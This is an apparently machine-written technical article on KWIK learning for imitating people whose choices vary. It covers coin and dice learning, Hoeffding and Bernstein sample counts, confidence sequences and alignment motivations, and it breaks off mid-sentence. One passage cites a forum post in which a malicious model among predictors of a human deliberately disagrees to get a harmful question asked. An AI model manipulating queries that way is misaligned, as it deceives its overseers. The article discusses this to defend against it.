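# KWIK learning of probabilities and noisy outputs, for imitators of people whose choices vary

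## What the learner promises, and what changes when the human's choices vary

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced KWIK learning, a framework in machine learning theory named after the paper's title. A KWIK learner receives a series of questions. It must answer each one with either a prediction whose error is within a set tolerance or "I don't know". After an "I don't know", it sees an answer from which it can learn. It may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

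Such a learner can be used for imitation, where a program takes over decisions from a person and hands back the ones it cannot yet predict. This is fairly simple if the person always answers the same question in the same way, but people often don't. A person who may choose differently each time the same question comes up is called a stochastic demonstrator. To imitate such a person, the program has to learn how often they make each choice, even though it observes only individual choices.

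### The protocol

The learner starts with a hypothesis class H, which is a set of candidate rules from inputs to outputs, and with two numbers, the accuracy ε and the failure probability δ. The environment (whatever supplies the questions) picks one rule h* from H as the true one and keeps it hidden. Then these steps repeat:

1. The environment picks an input x, the situation or question for this step, and shows it to the learner.
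2. The learner either outputs a prediction ŷ or defers. The symbol for deferring is ⊥.
3. If the learner predicted, ŷ must lie within ε of the true output y = h*(x). The learner gets no feedback.
4. If the learner deferred, it receives an observation z of the output at x.

The framework requires every prediction to be accurate to within ε, and a single prediction outside that range makes the entire run a failure. It also requires the number of deferrals over the run to stay below a fixed limit B(ε, δ), called the KWIK bound, however the environment chooses the inputs. A learner could meet the first requirement alone by always deferring, or the second alone by always guessing.

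The failure probability δ covers the run as a whole. Setting δ to 0.05 allows one run in twenty to contain any wrong predictions, whether the run has a hundred inputs or a million. This is a much stronger promise than a 5% error rate, which would allow 5% of the predictions to be wrong. The promise has to be this strong because step 3 gives no feedback. Once the learner commits on an input, meaning that it starts to predict and act there without asking, the protocol gives it no way to find out that it was wrong.

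Older models of learning give weaker guarantees. In the PAC ("probably approximately correct") model, the learner studies labelled examples before it predicts, and the guarantee assumes that all inputs come from one fixed distribution. In the mistake-bound model, an adversary may choose the inputs, but the guarantee limits only the total number of mistakes the learner makes. KWIK allows adversarial inputs and also forbids mistakes. Adversarial inputs matter for an imitator even if nobody is hostile, because its own actions influence which situations come up next. Inputs that depend on the learner's earlier outputs and actions are called adaptive inputs, and a guarantee that holds for every sequence of inputs also holds for them.

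A KWIK learner can need far more deferrals than a mistake-bound learner makes mistakes. One example is the class of rules of the form "answer yes only if all of these features are present", where n yes-or-no features are available. Li and colleagues point out that a mistake-bound learner can guess "no" when uncertain and make at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) deferrals. With 40 features, that is 41 mistakes against about a million deferrals. The KWIK promise also assumes that the problem is realizable, meaning that the true rule belongs to H. Li and colleagues want the limit on deferrals to hold even when the true rule is outside H, but the predictions then carry no guarantee.

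### The target and the observation

Steps 3 and 4 involve two different quantities, the target y, which the learner has to predict, and the observation z, which it sees after deferring. In the noise-free case, z equals y. With a coin, y is the probability of heads and z is the result of one toss, so z is 1 with probability y and 0 otherwise. With additive noise, z is y plus a random error with mean zero, like the reading of a thermometer that can be a little too high or too low.

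When there is noise, the learner never sees y, but its predictions must still be accurate about y. For a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, a prediction of 0.7 is correct however the coin lands, and a prediction of 1 is a mistake even if it lands heads.

Without noise, the learner can defer the first time an input x appears, store the answer and repeat it whenever x returns, so it defers once per distinct input. If H is finite, the learner can often defer less by eliminating rules. It defers only when the remaining rules in H give different outputs for x, and the answer then eliminates at least one of them, so it defers at most |H| − 1 times.

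Both methods fail when outputs are noisy. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.7. After one toss the stored answer is either 1 or 0, with an error of 0.3 or 0.7, and the error stays the same however often the learner repeats that answer. For elimination, suppose the candidates are "heads 70% of the time" and "heads 30% of the time". One head multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 7/3 but rules out neither. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, make the same point about human demonstrators, that a model may be right even if it gave the observed choice a low probability.

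The learner can still estimate by averaging. It defers on the same input repeatedly, treats the answers as independent tosses, and uses their mean as its estimate. The number of tosses it needs depends on ε and δ. Li and colleagues remark that if the learner could observe the bias directly, a single deferral would be enough. They had no general method for converting a noise-free KWIK learner into one that tolerates noise, and listed this as an open problem. In one of their examples, a learner must predict the distance from any point in the plane to a hidden point. It needs three deferrals when the distances are exact, but they knew of no bound for noisy distances.

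A learner of noisy outputs also has to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about a coin's bias shrinks with more tosses, but uncertainty about how the next toss will land remains even when the bias is known. A program that asks for help whenever the next answer is hard to guess will keep asking forever about a 70/30 choice. *Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers* (2020) measured a mild version of this on a set of navigation tasks. Two methods that treated the teacher's variability as a reason to ask raised their query rates by about 8% when the teachers behaved randomly. The paper's own method, which separates the teacher's variability from the learner's ignorance, raised its rate by about 2%.

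### A doctor who orders the test 70% of the time

Suppose a doctor sees many patients whose records are identical in everything the imitator can read, and orders the same blood test for 70% of them. The input x is the record, the target y is 0.7, and each observation z is one decision, recorded as 1 if the doctor orders the test and 0 if not.

An imitator trained to give the most likely label orders the test for all of these patients. An imitator that matches the distribution decides randomly for each patient, ordering the test with probability 0.7. Over 1,000 patients, the doctor and the matching imitator each order about 700 tests, while the most-likely-label imitator orders 1,000.

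Yet the most-likely-label imitator scores better on the usual measure, the rate of agreement with the doctor's actual decisions. It agrees 70% of the time, while an imitator that draws independently at random with the doctor's probabilities agrees only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. So a developer who uses this measure will choose the most-likely-label imitator, which tests every patient.

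Total variation distance ranks them the other way. For two distributions P and Q over the same set of choices, it is half the summed absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|, summed over all choices a.

The doctor's distribution is (0.7, 0.3) and the most-likely-label imitator's is (1, 0), so the distance is ½ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. An imitator that orders with probability 0.65 is at distance 0.05. The sum is halved because it counts any probability that moves from one choice to another twice, once where it is missing and once where it is in excess. Some authors, including Cohen and colleagues, don't halve the sum and report the ℓ1 distance, which is twice as large. The total variation distance is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Here that event is "no test", which has probability 0.3 under the doctor and 0 under the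 imitator.

With only two choices, the total variation distance between the doctor and an imitator that orders with probability p̂ is |p̂ − p|, where p is the doctor's own rate. The KWIK accuracy requirement for a coin therefore already limits this distance. The limit ε has to be small, because at ε = 0.3 a learner could predict 1 for this doctor and still satisfy the requirement.

### When to match the distribution and when to take the likeliest answer

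Matching the person's distribution is the right aim when the variation itself matters. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an employee at a travel agency who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. Each restaurant has four features, such as a Michelin star or plenty of vegetarian dishes, and each client wants each feature a third of the time, two thirds of the time or always. A client quits once some other pattern of preferences explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than their own. Suppose an imitator always sends a client the most likely choice. If the client wants exactly one feature two thirds of the time, the imitator includes it every time, and the rival explanation "always" gains a factor of 3/2 per recommendation. The client leaves at the twelfth recommendation, when the factor passes 100. Cohen and colleagues' own imitator, which tries to match the employee's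 distribution and asks her when unsure, lost no client in 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps. It asked about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, since clients needed one on only three eighths of the steps.

Spot checks are a starker case. An inspector who audits a random 5% of similar tax returns deters cheating on all of them. The most likely choice for any single return is "no audit", so an imitator that always makes that choice audits nobody. Its total variation distance from the inspector is only 0.05 on each return, so an imitator can be close to a person by this measure and still never make one of the person's rare choices.

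The most likely answer is the better aim when the person is trying to find the one right answer and sometimes misses. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* opens with a physician who classifies a mass on a mammogram as cancerous, then looks at the same image again and classifies it as benign. An imitator should not reproduce this inconsistency. If every patient in the example should get the blood test and the doctor forgets it 30% of the time, an imitator that always orders it does better than the doctor. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) lists removing such noise as one of five ways a system trained only to imitate people can outperform them.

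But always giving the most likely answer makes common choices more common, including mistakes. If the doctor gets some kind of case wrong 60% of the time, the imitator gets it wrong every time. It is also often unclear whether variation is error. According to *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, a review of the literature, urologists make different judgements about whether to start or change a medication for patients with the same characteristics. Some of that may be carelessness, and some may reflect options that are about equally good. *Measuring clinical uncertainty and equipoise by applying the agreement study methodology* describes how to measure this kind of disagreement by putting the same cases to many clinicians, but it rejects the idea of finding the right treatment by polling them. Whether doctors should order a test is a medical question that can't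 be settled by showing that most of them do.

Neither aim handles the case where the human's choice depends on a fact missing from the input. Suppose the doctor orders the test for patients who look pale, but the record does not mention pallor. The matching imitator then orders about the right number of tests, but some of them for the wrong patients. If 700 of 1,000 patients are pale, it tests about 490 of them and about 210 of the other 300. The remedy is to add pallor to the input.

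A designer does not have to settle all this before learning starts. With an accurate estimate of the 0.7, the designer can either sample from it or round it to "order", and rounding gives the more likely label as long as the estimate is more than ε from one half. The designer cannot recover the 0.7 from a learner trained only to predict the most likely label. That seems a good reason to make the probability the target, even where the variation may turn out to be error.

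### From exploration to the imitation of people

The framework grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and has to decide when to explore. Rmax, an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, estimates the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. It treats an estimate as known once it has enough data, and steers the program towards what is still unknown. Li and colleagues set out to isolate the property of the learning component that makes this kind of exploration efficient. So from the start, the subject included probabilities that the learner sees only through single samples.

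Their opening example shows what goes wrong without that property. An agent must find the lowest-cost of three paths. The cost of each edge is a weighted sum of three known features, but the agent does not know the weights. It tries the middle path, which costs 13, and fits weights to what it saw. Those weights predict a cost of 14 for each of the other two paths, so the agent takes the middle path forever, although the top path costs 12. A KWIK learner identifies which edge costs follow from the data. It defers on an edge of the top path, so the agent tries that path and finds that it costs less.

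Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as their operators intend, wanted the same property for a different reason. In their 2016 research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues looked for guarantees that a system makes no significant mistakes after some period, and they cited KWIK as a precedent. They discussed it as a way for a system to notice that its training data leave a question open and to ask a human. They then discussed imitation, in which a system has to answer ordinary-language questions as a particular person would, with some statistical guarantee that its answers eventually become reliably good.

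Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, an encyclopedia-style article on alignment, applies KWIK learning to predicting a human's answers. The system predicts the answers where its predictions are reliable and collects the human's real answers elsewhere. The article prefers KWIK to ordinary active learning because a learner that picks its own questions may pick weird ones. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, a forum post, gives a more worrying version of this objection, in which a malicious model among several models of the human could cause a harmful question to be asked by deliberately disagreeing with the others about it. Under KWIK, the questions come from the task, so a malicious model has much less opportunity to do this.

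Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that efficient KWIK learners existed only for simple hypothesis classes, such as small finite sets and linear rules with few dimensions, and that useful guarantees required one hypothesis whose probabilities were always well calibrated. Cohen and colleagues later went beyond simple classes with an imitator that needs only a countable list of candidate models that includes the true one. However, it doesn't stop asking after a fixed number of questions, though its chance of asking shrinks over time. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) uses that imitator to restrain a reinforcement learner, and acknowledges that a continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback.

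## Two possible answers: how many times to ask before committing

The simplest noisy problem has one input and two possible answers, as with the doctor who either orders the blood test or doesn't. The learner has to estimate the rate p at which the doctor orders it. Li and colleagues solve this with what they call the coin-learning algorithm:

1. Work out a number T from ε and δ.
2. Defer the first T times the input appears, and count how often the human answers "order".
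3. Divide that count by T, and predict the resulting frequency p̂ whenever the input appears again.

*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) lists this among the basic building blocks of KWIK learning. The learner defers exactly T times whatever the human does, so T is the KWIK bound. Only the accuracy of p̂ depends on chance. If the T answers are unrepresentative, every later prediction for this input is wrong, so T must be large enough that this happens with probability at most δ.

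### Where the number comes from

The number comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If T independent results, each between 0 and 1, have the same true mean, the probability that their average differs from that mean by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2Tε²). In *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1963, reprinted 1994), Hoeffding derived bounds that depend only on the range of the results, so they suit a learner that knows nothing about p beforehand.

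To prove this, let S be the number of "order" answers, which is Tp on average. If p̂ is too high by ε or more, then S − Tp is at least Tε, so for any positive number λ, e^(λ(S − Tp)) is at least e^(λTε). A positive quantity reaches k times its average with probability at most 1/k, so the probability of such an overestimate is at most the average of e^(λ(S − Tp)) divided by e^(λTε). Because the answers are independent, that average is a product of T factors, one per answer, and Hoeffding proved that each factor is at most e^(λ²/8). The bound is then e^(T(λ²/8 − λε)), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2Tε²). The same bound holds for underestimates, so the probability of an error of ε or more in either direction is at most 2e^(−2Tε²).

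The learner needs 2e^(−2Tε²) ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives

T ≥ (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 50 × ln 40 ≈ 184.4, so the learner asks 185 times. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, it is 200 × ln 200 ≈ 1,059.7, so it asks 1,060 times. The same calculation for other settings gives:

| Accuracy ε | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185 | 265 | 381 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,060 | 1,521 |
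| 0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 | 38,005 |

Halving ε quadruples the count, because ε enters as a square. Reducing δ has a much smaller effect, because the count depends only on its logarithm. At ε = 0.1, going from one failed run in twenty to one in a million raises the count from 185 to 726, slightly less than halving ε would. A designer can therefore set δ very low, but has to choose ε carefully.

The formula overestimates how many answers are needed. If p is one half, where answers vary most, an estimate from 185 answers is off by more than 0.1 only about half a percent of the time, and roughly 100 answers would keep the failure rate below 5%. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved on Hoeffding's bounds until 1995, when Talagrand added missing factors to two of them. Calculating the probabilities exactly can reduce the number of answers by perhaps half, but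 the number still grows with 1/ε².

### Why no learner can do much better

A lower bound on the number of answers must hold for every possible method. The note *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds* describes such results as claims that every test based on n samples is wrong at least a certain fraction of the time. For coins, the argument uses two biases that are hard to tell apart.

Suppose one doctor orders the test for slightly under 40% of patients and another for slightly over 60%. An estimate within 0.1 of the true rate is below one half for the first doctor and above one half for the second. So any learner accurate to within 0.1 can tell the two doctors apart, and it needs at least as many answers as the best method for doing that.

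The best method is to go with the majority of the answers. Each "order" multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% doctor by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each "don't order" divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the two counts matters. With the 40% doctor, "don't order" leads by 0.2T on average after T answers, but chance typically shifts this lead by about √T. After 25 answers, the expected lead and the typical shift are both about 5, and the majority is wrong about 15% of the time. It takes about 65 answers to bring this down to 5%, so a learner that fixes its number of questions in advance needs at least about 65 to guarantee ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

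In general, the lead grows like 2εT and the chance variation like √T, so the lead stands out only once T is some multiple of 1/ε². For doctors at 45% and 55%, the same calculation gives about 270 answers, again four times as many. The multiple grows with ln(1/δ), so the coin-learning algorithm is optimal up to a constant factor. A learner that can stop at any time needs fewer answers on average, because the early answers are sometimes lopsided enough to decide. But by a standard result on sequential tests, it still needs at least about 33 answers on average to tell the 40% and 60% doctors apart with a 5% chance of error either way.

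### A person who nearly always answers the same way

The doctors in that argument have rates near one half, and rates near 0 or 1 are much easier to estimate. If a doctor makes exceptions for at least 5% of patients, the probability that the doctor orders the test 90 times in a row is at most 0.95^90, or about 0.0099. So 90 identical answers rule out an exception rate of 5% or more at δ = 0.01, while the coin-learning algorithm needs 1,060 answers for ε = 0.05 and the same δ.

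The number of identical answers needed is ln(1/δ) divided by −ln(1 − ε), which is close to ln(1/δ)/ε for small ε. It grows with 1/ε, while the fixed count grows with 1/ε², so the advantage increases as ε shrinks. Ruling out a 1% exception rate takes 459 identical answers, against 26,492 answers for the fixed count. Smaller exception rates remain possible. A doctor who makes exceptions for 2% of patients still gives 90 identical answers about 16% of the time.

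The learner doesn't know beforehand which kind of doctor it has, but it can plan for both by giving half of δ to each possibility. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, it asks 104 times and commits if all the answers are the same. Otherwise it keeps asking until it has 1,199 answers and uses the observed frequency. If the doctor makes an exception once in 1,000 patients, the learner stops at 104 about 90% of the time. If the doctor orders for 70% of patients, the learner almost certainly needs all 1,199 answers, 139 more than it would need without the early check. The plan works because the learner fixes both checkpoints before the first answer arrives.

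### What goes wrong when the learner checks after every answer

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a number of answers fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover a learner that checks after every answer and stops as soon as the evidence looks good enough. Every extra check gives such a learner another chance to stop on misleading evidence, and it will often do so.

Suppose a learner commits to "always order" after any 90 identical answers in a row, rather than only when the first 90 are identical. If the doctor makes exceptions for 5% of patients, the first 90 answers mislead the learner about 1% of the time. But a run of 90 appears within 1,060 answers about 40% of the time, and a learner that keeps asking is certain to see one eventually.

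A similar mistake is to stop asking when the estimate looks stable. An average over t answers changes by at most 1/t when the next answer arrives, so after 50 answers no single answer can move it by more than 0.02. This holds whether the average is close to p or far from it. For the doctor who orders 70% of the time, an average over 50 answers is typically off by about 0.065.

In *Efficient Stopping Rules*, Mnih (2008) tested a published rule that decides from the samples so far how many it needs, on the assumption that averages follow a bell curve. The rule should have missed its target accuracy in at most 10% of runs. When it could stop after 30 samples, which is enough according to statistical folklore, it missed in 25% of runs on normally distributed data and about 36% on data with heavier tails. With a minimum of 500 samples, the figures fell to about 10% and 13%. These percentages don't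 carry over to a doctor's yes-or-no decisions, because the tests used numerical data and a relative error target, but relying on early samples to decide how many are needed is a weakness there too.

### Stopping early with a valid guarantee

One remedy is to divide δ among the checks. If the check after t answers may fail with probability δ/(t(t + 1)), the failure probabilities add up to at most δ, however many checks there are. Each check then has to meet a much stricter standard. With Hoeffding's inequality, the learner gains nothing by checking repeatedly, because the width of the interval depends only on the number of answers. To stop early, the learner needs an interval that is narrower when the answers vary less.

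Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert (2008), in *Empirical Bernstein Stopping*, use such an interval. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of t results between 0 and 1 is within

σ √(2 ln(3/δ)/t) + 3 ln(3/δ)/t

of the true mean. Here σ is the standard deviation of the results so far. For yes-or-no answers, it is √(p̂(1 − p̂)), which is about 0.46 when the doctor orders 70% of the time and 0 when all the answers agree. In that case only the second term remains, and it shrinks with 1/t. The second term is necessary because a few identical answers can make σ zero even when the doctor does vary.

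Checking after every answer adds a large overhead. If the doctor always orders the test, a learner using the failure probabilities above needs 1,193 answers at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, more than the fixed count of 1,060. Failure probabilities that fall more slowly, in proportion to 1/t^1.1, reduce this to about 940. The method does better at smaller ε. At ε = 0.01, the learner needs about 7,000 answers with the original failure probabilities, compared with a fixed count of 26,492. *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (Maurer and Pontil, 2009) improved the constants in bounds of this kind.

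Mnih and colleagues reduce the overhead by checking less often. If each check comes after 1.5 times as many answers as the previous one, there are only about 17 checks in the first 1,060 answers, so each can have a larger share of δ. They also use an inequality that covers all the answers between two checks, so the learner can stop after any answer.

Their paper deals with relative error (error as a fraction of the true mean), while KWIK learning needs a fixed ε. Mnih's thesis adapts the method to a fixed ε and compares it with the Hoeffding count on averages of random numbers. The fixed count needed fewer samples when ε was large or the data varied a lot, and the adaptive rule needed fewer when ε and the variance were both small. Mnih then ran both rules together, giving each half of δ, and stopped as soon as either rule's stopping condition was met. The combination needed only slightly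 more samples than the better of the two rules. For an imitator, it also keeps a firm KWIK bound of 1,199 at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

Rules with strict guarantees tend to be overcautious. In the thesis's experiments on relative error, none of them missed its target in 1,700 runs each, although the settings allowed misses in 10% of runs. Mnih attributes part of this caution to adding up the failure probabilities of all the checks, which overstates the total risk.

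A confidence sequence avoids that addition. It gives an interval after every answer, and with probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true mean. The learner can therefore check the interval after every answer and stop once it is narrow enough. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) builds these sequences from imaginary bets. For each possible value m of the mean, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on the coming answers at odds that would be fair if m were the true mean. If m is the true mean, the probability that the gambler ever reaches 1/δ units is at most δ, so the learner can reject m if the gambler gets there.

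The 90 identical answers are the special case in which the gambler stakes everything on "order" each time. If the claim is that the doctor orders for 95% of patients, each "order" multiplies the money by 1/0.95, so after 90 of them it passes 100 and the learner can reject the claim at δ = 0.01. A single exception bankrupts the gambler, so the learner can't reject the claim after a later run of 90. A more careful gambler could bet as if the exception rate were 1%, so that each "order" multiplies the money by 0.99/0.95 and each exception multiplies it by 0.01/0.05. This gambler needs 112 identical answers to reach 100, but can recover from an exception with about 39 further "order" answers.

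In their simulations, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found that betting gave far narrower intervals than Hoeffding or empirical Bernstein methods, but their theory did not fully explain the size of the improvement. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) sought to explain it by studying how narrow any valid interval can be. An imitator of yes-or-no decisions should expect smaller gains. One prominent example uses numbers that cluster around 0.25 with a standard deviation of about 0.07, while yes-or-no answers with the same mean have a standard deviation of 0.43. With two answers, early stopping mainly helps when the person is nearly consistent. For a doctor whose choices split 70/30, the fixed count is simple, and it is hard to do much better.

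### Counting answers that are not independent

All these counts assume that each answer is a fresh draw with the same probability p. Mnih points out that this assumption excludes poker players who adapt their strategy between games. People who answer an imitator's questions may adapt too. A doctor who gets the same record twice in an afternoon may remember the first decision and repeat it. In the extreme case, the learner commits after collecting 90 identical answers that all repeat a single decision.

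Milder dependence also makes the estimate less accurate. Suppose the learner collects 185 answers in groups of five that always agree, perhaps because the doctor makes one decision and applies it to five visits by the same patient. The learner then has only 37 independent decisions. At δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's formula gives an accuracy of 0.22 for 37 independent answers, compared with 0.1 for 185. For the 70/30 doctor, the chance that the estimate is off by more than 0.1 is about one in five.

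Confidence sequences don't solve this problem. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas require only that each result has the same expected value given all the earlier ones, which is weaker than independence when results can take many values. But the expected value of a yes-or-no answer is the probability of "yes", which determines the answer's whole distribution, so for these answers the condition amounts to independence. The practical remedy is to count decisions instead of recorded answers, for example one per patient, and to space out repeated questions so that the doctor has to decide afresh. Some dependence, along with gradual changes in the doctor's habits, will show up only in later checks on the imitator.

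## Many possible answers and many situations

A doctor treating an infection may choose among ten antibiotics, so the learner has to predict ten probabilities that add up to one. This is dice learning, since each answer is like one roll of a loaded die with n sides. As with a coin, the learner defers a fixed number of times T and then predicts the frequencies it observed. Its prediction has to be within ε of the doctor's distribution in total variation distance.

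*How Does Independence Help Generalization?* (2022) gives a reason to measure the error this way. If two distributions are within ε in total variation, the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 differs by at most ε between them. So if a designer scores the antibiotics from 0 to 1 for cost, the imitator's average score is within ε of the doctor's. The same holds for any other such score the designer thinks of later.

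### One coin learner per answer

The obvious method is to run a coin learner for each antibiotic, which estimates how often the doctor chooses that antibiotic rather than any other. Each answer counts as a toss of all ten coins, so the coin learners can share the same answers. But if every frequency may be off by ε′, the total variation distance may be as large as nε′/2. Each coin learner therefore needs an accuracy of 2ε/n, and a failure probability of δ/n so that the n failure probabilities add up to δ. The coin formula then gives

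T = (n²/(8ε²)) ln(2n/δ).

For ten antibiotics at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, each coin learner needs accuracy 0.01 and failure probability 0.001, which takes 38,005 answers. Doubling the number of antibiotics more than quadruples the number of answers needed.

This calculation allows for all ten frequencies being off by 0.01 at once, which is very unlikely. It also treats every antibiotic as if the doctor chose it half the time. An antibiotic's frequency has a standard deviation of 0.5/√T if the doctor chooses it half the time, 0.3/√T if the doctor chooses it 10% of the time, and about 0.1/√T at 1%. When there are many possible answers, most of them have to be rare, so most of the errors are small. Balsubramani describes dice learning as a reduction to n coins, yet gives a bound that grows with n ln n instead of n². Deriving that bound requires using the fact that rare answers have smaller errors.

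### Bounding the total error directly

Bounding the average total error gives a better count. If an answer has probability p, the squared error of its frequency is p(1 − p)/T on average, so its average absolute error is at most √(p(1 − p)/T). The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute errors. The sum of these bounds is largest when all n answers are equally likely, so the expected distance is at most ½√((n − 1)/T).

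The actual distance may be larger than its average. McDiarmid's inequality limits how much larger, for any quantity that depends on many independent results and that no single result can change by much. Changing one of the doctor's answers moves a share of 1/T from one antibiotic to another, so it changes the distance by at most 1/T. The inequality then says that the distance exceeds its average by t or more with probability at most e^(−2Tt²). Setting this equal to δ gives t = √(ln(1/δ)/(2T)). With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance is therefore at most

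½√((n − 1)/T) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2T)).

This has to be no more than ε, which gives

T = (√(n − 1)/2 + √(ln(1/δ)/2))² / ε².

For the ten antibiotics, T is (1.5 + 1.517)²/0.0025, or 3,642 answers. That is less than a tenth of the count for separate coin learners. For large n, T grows with n/ε² instead of n²/ε². *Pure Exploration Bandit Problem with General Reward Functions Depending on Full Distributions* (2021) uses the same two-part bound for choosing among options with random rewards, but with n in place of n − 1, which would raise the count here to 3,841.

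Canonne (2020), in *A short note on learning discrete distributions*, gives a second proof that is shorter and, for ten answers, better. Total variation distance is the largest error in the probability of any event, and an event here is a set of antibiotics. There are 2ⁿ such sets. For each one, the learner is in effect tossing a coin that lands heads when the doctor picks something from the set, and Hoeffding's inequality says that the frequency of heads is too high by more than ε with probability at most e^(−2Tε²). Sets with frequencies that are too low need no separate treatment, because the frequency of the remaining antibiotics is then too high. So the learner needs 2ⁿe^(−2Tε²) ≤ δ, or

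T = (n ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2ε²).

This gives 2,308 answers for the ten antibiotics. With two possible answers, only two of the four sets can have a wrong frequency, since the empty set always has frequency 0 and the full set always has frequency 1. Counting only those two sets gives the coin formula exactly. At δ = 0.01, the McDiarmid count is smaller with more than about 240 possible answers. A designer can calculate both counts before learning starts and use the smaller.

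Both counts are conservative. If the doctor chooses all ten antibiotics equally often, an estimate from 2,308 answers is typically off by about 0.025, half of what ε allows. But every method needs a number of answers that grows with n/ε². Suppose the ten antibiotics form five pairs, and the doctor chooses from each pair 20% of the time. In each pair, the antibiotic the doctor prefers gets 12% of all choices and the other gets 8%. A learner that can't tell which one the doctor prefers is off by at least 0.02 on that pair, so to stay within 0.05 it has to be right about at least three of the five pairs. Finding the preferred antibiotic in a pair is like finding which side a 60/40 coin favours, but only one answer in five concerns that pair, so the learner needs about five times as many answers as for a single coin. With n possible answers there are n/2 pairs, so the number of answers needed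 grows in proportion to n. Canonne states the general result that the number of samples needed is of order (n + ln(1/δ))/ε², and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

*Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) shows how badly a learner can do with far fewer than n samples. Suppose a person uses 500 of 1,000 possible answers equally often. After seeing 50 answers, the learner knows at most 50 of the 500 and can only guess the rest. Whatever distribution it predicts, the total variation distance between that distribution and the person's is likely to be nearly one half.

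Some distributions are easier to learn than others. Valiant and Valiant, in *Instance Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions*, show that a learner can often get a significantly more accurate estimate by correcting the raw frequencies, without assuming anything about the distribution. This doesn't reduce the worst-case number of deferrals, which is what the KWIK bound measures.

Raw frequencies also give probability zero to any answer that has not come up yet. An antibiotic that the doctor chooses for one patient in 500 is missing from 2,308 answers about 1% of the time. This omission accounts for an error of only 0.002 in total variation, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the prediction from the truth is infinite when the prediction gives probability zero to something that can happen. Canonne notes that no finite number of samples can guarantee a finite divergence for raw frequencies,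 and that adding a small constant to every count solves the problem.

### The constant in the 2011 paper

The journal version of Li and colleagues' paper, published in 2011, gives a different count for dice learning:

T = (n/(8ε²)) ln(2n/δ).

A die with two sides is a coin, so we can check the die formula against the coin formula at n = 2. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the die formula gives 600 answers and the coin formula gives 1,060. The coin formula is somewhat cautious, so fewer than 1,060 answers could be enough, but 600 is too few. If the doctor chooses each of two options half the time, a frequency based on 600 answers is off by more than 0.05 about 1.3% of the time, and δ allows only 1%. The shortfall gets worse as δ shrinks. At a δ of one in a million, the die formula gives 1,521 answers, and the estimate fails about once in 10,000 runs, which is 100 times as often as δ allows.

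The printed count is what the coin formula gives if each frequency may differ from its probability by up to 2ε/√n. For two options, that allows an error of 1.41ε, or about 0.07 in this example. With only two options, the error in either frequency equals the total variation distance, so the count is too low for an accuracy of ε.

For larger n, the printed formula is high enough. The table compares it with the other counts at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01:

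| Possible answers n | One coin learner per answer | 2011 formula | Expected error plus McDiarmid | Counting sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8,635 | 1,727 | 2,535 | 1,615 |
| 10 | 38,005 | 3,801 | 3,642 | 2,308 |
| 100 | 4,951,744 | 49,518 | 16,861 | 14,784 |
| 1,000 | about 610 million | 610,304 | 120,006 | 139,551 |

With five or more possible answers and δ at 0.05 or below, the 2011 formula always gives a larger number of answers than counting sets does, so it is safe there but higher than necessary. The paper's claimed order of growth, n ln(n/δ)/ε², is therefore correct as an upper limit, but the constant 1/8 is not valid for every n.

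An older proof supports the same order of growth. In *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade (2003) needed to estimate the probability that an action leads to each of N possible next states. Kakade notes that a straightforward analysis gives a sample count that grows with N², and avoids this by setting different accuracies for likely and unlikely outcomes. If an outcome has a probability above 1/N, its estimate may be off by at most ε/2 times that probability. These errors add up to at most ε/2, because the probabilities add up to at most one. The estimate for a rarer outcome may be off by at most ε/(2N), and since there are at most N of these, their errors also add up to at most ε/2. Meeting both requirements takes on the order of (N/ε²) ln(N/δ) samples.

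Kakade's ε bounds the sum of the absolute errors, which is twice the total variation distance. The proof doesn't specify the constant. The ln N factor comes from splitting δ among the outcomes. Canonne's proofs avoid this factor by bounding the distance as a whole or by using a union bound over sets of outcomes.

### Many unrelated situations

So far the same patient record has come up repeatedly. Now suppose the records fall into 40 groups, and the doctor's choices in one group give no information about the choices in the others. Li and colleagues handle this with the input-partition algorithm, which runs a separate learner for each group. When a patient arrives, the algorithm passes the record to the learner for its group, which either predicts or defers.

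Each learner gets a failure probability of δ/40, so that the probability of any failure is at most δ. With two possible answers, such as ordering a test or not, the coin formula gives

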